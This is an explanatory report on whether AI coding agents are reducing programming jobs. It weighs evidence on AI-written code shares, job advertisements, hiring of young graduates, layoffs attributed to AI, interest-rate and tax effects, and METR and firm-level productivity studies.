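At the end of January, Cherny wrote on X that Claude had written all of his code for more than two months, and "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* that a company spokesperson gave a lower figure of 70 to 90 percent. For Claude Code itself, the figure was about 90 percent. Figures elsewhere were much lower. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive had said AI wrote about 30 percent of the company's code, and a study in Science estimated that AI wrote about 29 percent of new Python functions on GitHub in the United States.

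These shares have probably risen since, but they measure only writing code, which is part of an engineer's job. Cherny submitted 27 sets of changes in one day, all written by Claude, and still checked the code himself. Amodei's phrase "end to end" presumably also covers deciding what to build, checking it and keeping it running.

Tests of the newest models suggest that they can't yet do all of that. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's actual work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The evaluation group METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain.

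Neither test settles whether Amodei's prediction was right. Epoch AI's work is research, which may be harder to hand over to AI than routine programming, and automating AI research is harder than doing an ordinary engineer's job. Models may already do "most" of the work at a company like Anthropic, if work means writing code. "Maybe all" looks wrong so far, though about six weeks of Amodei's twelve months remain.

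### Jobs, advertisements and hires

Employment in the industry has fallen only slightly. *Good Night, and Good Luck*, by the developer Pallás (2026), cites US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for companies in computer systems design and related services. These companies employed 2.48 million people at the peak in March 2023 and 2.36 million in September 2026, a fall of 5 percent. The industry is still larger than it was before the pandemic. But this count includes the companies' accountants and salespeople, and it leaves out programmers who work for banks or hospitals.

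Job advertisements fell much further and have partly recovered. The *2025 Q4 US Tech Labor Market Update* (2026), from Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, shows about as many American advertisements for software developers around the time Amodei spoke as a year earlier. Indeed Hiring Lab reported in July that by the summer the number was almost 15 percent higher than on 24 February 2025, the day Anthropic first released Claude Code. Advertisements for all jobs fell by 7 percent over the same period. Unless software advertisements had dropped sharply in the month before Claude Code's release, most of their rise came after Amodei's forecast.

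Advertisements for programming jobs were still 27.5 percent below their February 2020 level, while advertisements for all jobs had returned to theirs. Senior positions accounted for 71 percent of the increase in programming advertisements between May 2025 and May 2026, and jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37 percent, with some jobs in both groups.

Figures for technology companies alone look worse. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) covers openings at more than 9,000 such companies worldwide. Openings for engineers grew 29 percent in 2024, 15 percent in 2025 and only 2.5 percent over the latest year, and there were fewer in November 2026 than in March. Indeed's figures cover American employers of every kind, so both sets of figures could be right if much of the new demand came from outside technology.

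Rachitsky also reports that American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half of the 239,000 they hired at the 2022 peak. Hiring has fallen every year since that peak. He thinks openings have risen while hiring has fallen because good engineers are getting harder to find. Another possible explanation is that some companies advertise jobs they don't intend to fill. Pallás cites an estimate by Greenhouse, a recruiting software company, that 18 to 22 percent of the advertisements on its platform were for such jobs.

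Employment can stay nearly stable while hiring is low if few people leave their jobs. So 2026 can seem fairly normal to someone who already has a programming job, even though people looking for their first one find very few openings.

### Young workers and new graduates

The best-known evidence on young workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a Stanford study revised in August 2026. It uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers. The study ranks occupations by how exposed they are to AI, and compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed two-fifths with workers of the same age in the rest.

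By June 2026, employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other group, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread job loss across the economy. The gap came mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from young people leaving or losing their jobs.

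About half of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in the comparison group, so the gap does not mean that 19 percent of these jobs disappeared. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the revision, also gives the change in each group since November 2022. For every 100 young workers then, the exposed occupations had about 89 in June 2026 and the comparison group had about 110, which is a gap of 19 percent. A graduate who gave up on programming and became a nurse would widen the gap twice, by leaving the exposed group and joining the comparison group.

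The study also covers workers other than programmers, and the gap remains when the researchers leave out technology companies and all computer occupations, so it must exist in other office work too. Pallás quotes Stanford's *AI Index 2026*, which reports that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 percent since 2024, while the number of older developers has grown.

Hiring straight from university has fallen even more. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles, reported in May 2025 that graduate hiring was down "over 50%" from 2019 at the 15 largest technology companies and over 30 percent at start-ups (SignalFire, 2025). The firm is sometimes misquoted as reporting a 55 percent fall.

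The June 2026 report, SignalFire (2026), puts the fall since 2019 at about 65 percent for 12 large technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, and about 76 percent for early-stage start-ups. SignalFire changed which companies it counted between the two reports, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of what happened in that year. The figures also cover graduates in every kind of job, including marketing and design.

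Engineering as a whole did much better. At the same 12 companies, hiring of engineers was 11 percent below its 2019 level, compared with 25 percent for all staff and 48 percent for designers. At the start-ups, it was 7 percent higher than in 2019. Engineers made up 55 percent of everyone the large companies hired, up from 46 percent.

SignalFire suggests that junior engineers can now slow a team down, because companies have more trouble reviewing code than writing it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer a related explanation. Employment of young workers fell in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks or written procedures, which AI reproduces well. Employment of experienced workers rose in occupations that rely more on knowledge gained through practice. If companies stop training beginners, they may run short of experienced engineers in a few years, but it is too early to see that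 in these figures.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Announced layoffs get more attention than hiring, but they are worse evidence about programmers. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. The totals below come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. The 2026 figure for AI comes from CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese article on the same report, and the 2025 figure for AI is calculated from the 160 percent increase given in that article.

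| Announced job cuts | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employers | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |
| Technology companies | 153,536 | 178,450 | +16% |
| Employer gave AI as the reason | About 55,000 | 142,393 | +160% |

Technology companies announced more job cuts than in 2025, although employers in general announced far fewer. Companies do not always carry out the cuts they announce, and the count includes all employees, not only programmers. According to SignalFire, engineers were less than 30 percent of the 4,000 people the payments company Block laid off in February, although they made up a larger share of its staff.

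The number of cuts blamed on AI also varies sharply from month to month. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to it in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. AI's share of all announced cuts rose from at most 3 percent to 28 percent in that one month. A jump that large can come from a few big announcements, but not from a gradual change in technology. Many of the cuts were outside software. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, as saying that the companies now citing AI included "consumer products makers and insurers".

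Employers may also have reasons to blame AI for job cuts that have other causes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, call this "AI washing". Block's founder, Jack Dorsey, credited AI with making smaller teams possible, but the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap gave AI as the main reason for cutting about 1,000 jobs in April, shortly after an activist investor demanded savings. When Intuit announced about 3,000 cuts in May, the press blamed AI, but the chief executive replied that "none of it had to do with AI".

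Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers to tick a box on their layoff notices if AI was a cause. None of the more than 160 companies that filed notices in the first year ticked it. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off. Employers may prefer not to tell a regulator that they have replaced people with machines, so the true number is probably higher. Still, the New York figure is hard to reconcile with the fifth of all announced job cuts that employers across the country blamed on AI.

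Some companies seem to have cut jobs because of what they expect AI to do. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21 percent had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and 2 percent had made them because of AI they were already using. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 32 percent of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in the next survey 14 percent said it had.

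### Interest rates, overhiring and the cost of AI

Even the fall in hiring, which nobody disputes, has several possible causes besides AI that can write code. American advertisements for software jobs peaked on 28 February 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT came out. Pallás calculates that 53 percent of the total fall in advertisements had happened by then. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates about two weeks after the peak, taking them from almost zero to more than 5 percent in about a year and a half. Software costs money to build before it earns any, so companies start fewer projects when borrowing is expensive.

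The companies had also hired unusually many people during the pandemic. Advertisements for software jobs peaked at 2.3 times their February 2020 level, and part of the fall was a return to normal. SignalFire's 2025 report said that the end of low interest rates, and the overhiring those rates had encouraged, might matter more than AI for graduates too.

A change in tax law also makes it harder to infer a cause from these dates. From 2022, American companies had to spread the tax deduction for developers' salaries over five years instead of taking it at once, which made developers more expensive to employ. Congress reversed this in July 2025. The recovery in software job advertisements began at about the same time as the spread of coding agents and this tax cut for companies that hire programmers. Indeed Hiring Lab calls the timing of Claude Code's launch "a coincidence that cannot be ignored",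 but the timing of the tax change is just as hard to ignore. Pallás found no serious study of how much the tax rule affected hiring.

Programmers can also lose their jobs because of AI even when it does none of their work. SignalFire thinks many companies have moved money from salaries to AI infrastructure, security and a few highly skilled specialists. Cisco, for example, cut about 4,000 jobs in a quarter with record revenue. Growth in jobs with "AI" in the title suggests that some of the redirected money pays other engineers.

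The gap among young workers remained after Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for interest rates and remote work, and it kept widening after rates had peaked. It was also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, which higher interest rates would not explain. AI is therefore a plausible cause of at least part of the gap.

But the gap shrank when the researchers accounted for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used. The gap was also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. The wider job market has also weakened. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).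 When companies stop hiring for any reason, graduates are usually the first to suffer.

### Whether each programmer produces more

AI could reduce demand for programmers by helping each of them get more done, or by letting people who cannot program make software they would otherwise have paid for. Researchers have mostly studied programmers' productivity, and their results depend on what they measure.

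METR ran the best-known trials. In the first, experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. With tools from early 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, with a plausible range of 2 to 39 percent longer.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial were now 18 percent faster with AI, and the 47 new participants were 4 percent faster. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect or slowed developers slightly.

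METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants did not submit some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without it. One developer avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, so the true speedup was probably larger. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged some developers from taking part, and those who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

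Newer studies avoid the problem by not requiring anyone to work without AI, so they can't show how much AI helps compared with working by hand. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, about how much more value they produced with AI. The workers estimated 1.4 to 2 times as much, according to an article from the publisher O'Reilly, but METR's earlier work had found such self-assessments quite unreliable.

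The latest experiment is METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, with the help of either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot covered only one task, whose result is easy to measure, so the speedup may not hold for other work.

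METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic has unusually skilled staff and early access to its models, so its experience is a poor guide to an ordinary software department.

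*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) has much better evidence about ordinary companies. It follows about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, and compares firms that adopted AI coding tools with those that adopted them later or not at all. After a firm adopted agents, its engineers wrote 30 percent more lines of code. The amount of finished work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12 percent.

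Much of the extra code got stuck in review. Colleagues took longer to check changes, commented more and sent more changes back. O'Reilly's article describes a similar pattern in data from CircleCI, whose service builds and tests code automatically. Activity on its platform rose by 59 percent, but the median team merged 7 percent fewer changes into the main version of its software.

Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in a firm's total staff, but their estimate for engineers is less precise and does not rule out a fall of up to 13.8 percent. Their data end four months after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, so they provide little evidence about newer models.

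These results do little to settle the argument over the Jevons paradox. At most of these firms, finished software did not yet take less labor to produce by March, so there was little reason for prices to fall or for customers to buy more. If agents become good enough to review code reliably, the number of engineers could rise or fall much faster than it has so far.

### Software that nobody pays a programmer to write

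There is much less evidence that non-programmers are replacing work they used to buy. The freelance marketplace Freelancer (2026) wrote in July that AI was taking over the "simple, templated end of coding work" and that demand was moving to harder jobs. Freelancer can see which jobs its customers stop posting, but it also has an interest in telling developers that demand is healthy. A small job can also disappear either because the customer did it with Claude Code or because a programmer using an agent now does it as part of a larger job.

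According to SignalFire, the share of engineers who specialize in the front end, the part of a program that users see, has fallen by about 25 percent since ChatGPT came out. Front-end work is also what beginners do most successfully with Claude Code, but SignalFire attributes the decline to other engineers, who can now build the front end themselves.

The main employment figures would miss much of this replacement even if it were common, because payroll records and the government's count of jobs at companies leave out the self-employed. Freelancers who build websites for photographers and small shops are among the first people likely to lose work to Claude Code. Rob Stephenson might have hired one to make his map of New York, or he might not have hired anyone.

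Home projects have probably had little effect on programming jobs so far. If one in a hundred of America's roughly 270 million adults cancelled a subscription worth $200 a year, as Casey Newton did with Squarespace, software companies would lose $540 million a year. Even if they had spent all of that on programmers at $85,000 each, it would have paid for about 6,400 jobs, or 0.3 percent of the 2.36 million jobs in computer systems design.

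Businesses could have a much larger effect than individuals. A company that makes its own $25,000 website saves as much money as 125 people do by canceling subscriptions like Newton's. Joe Bacus's welding shop now runs partly on software he might once have rented. Inside larger companies, a product manager who builds a working prototype may save an engineer several weeks of work.

Cherny predicted that everyone would become a product manager and write code, a change that would show up first in product manager jobs. Rachitsky found more openings for product managers in November than at any time in nearly four years, and product managers' share of hiring among five core technology jobs rose from 16 percent in 2021 to 21 percent. At the 12 large companies SignalFire studied, however, hiring of product managers was 39 percent lower than in 2019. Neither source shows how many of these product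 managers now write software that an engineer would have written for them.
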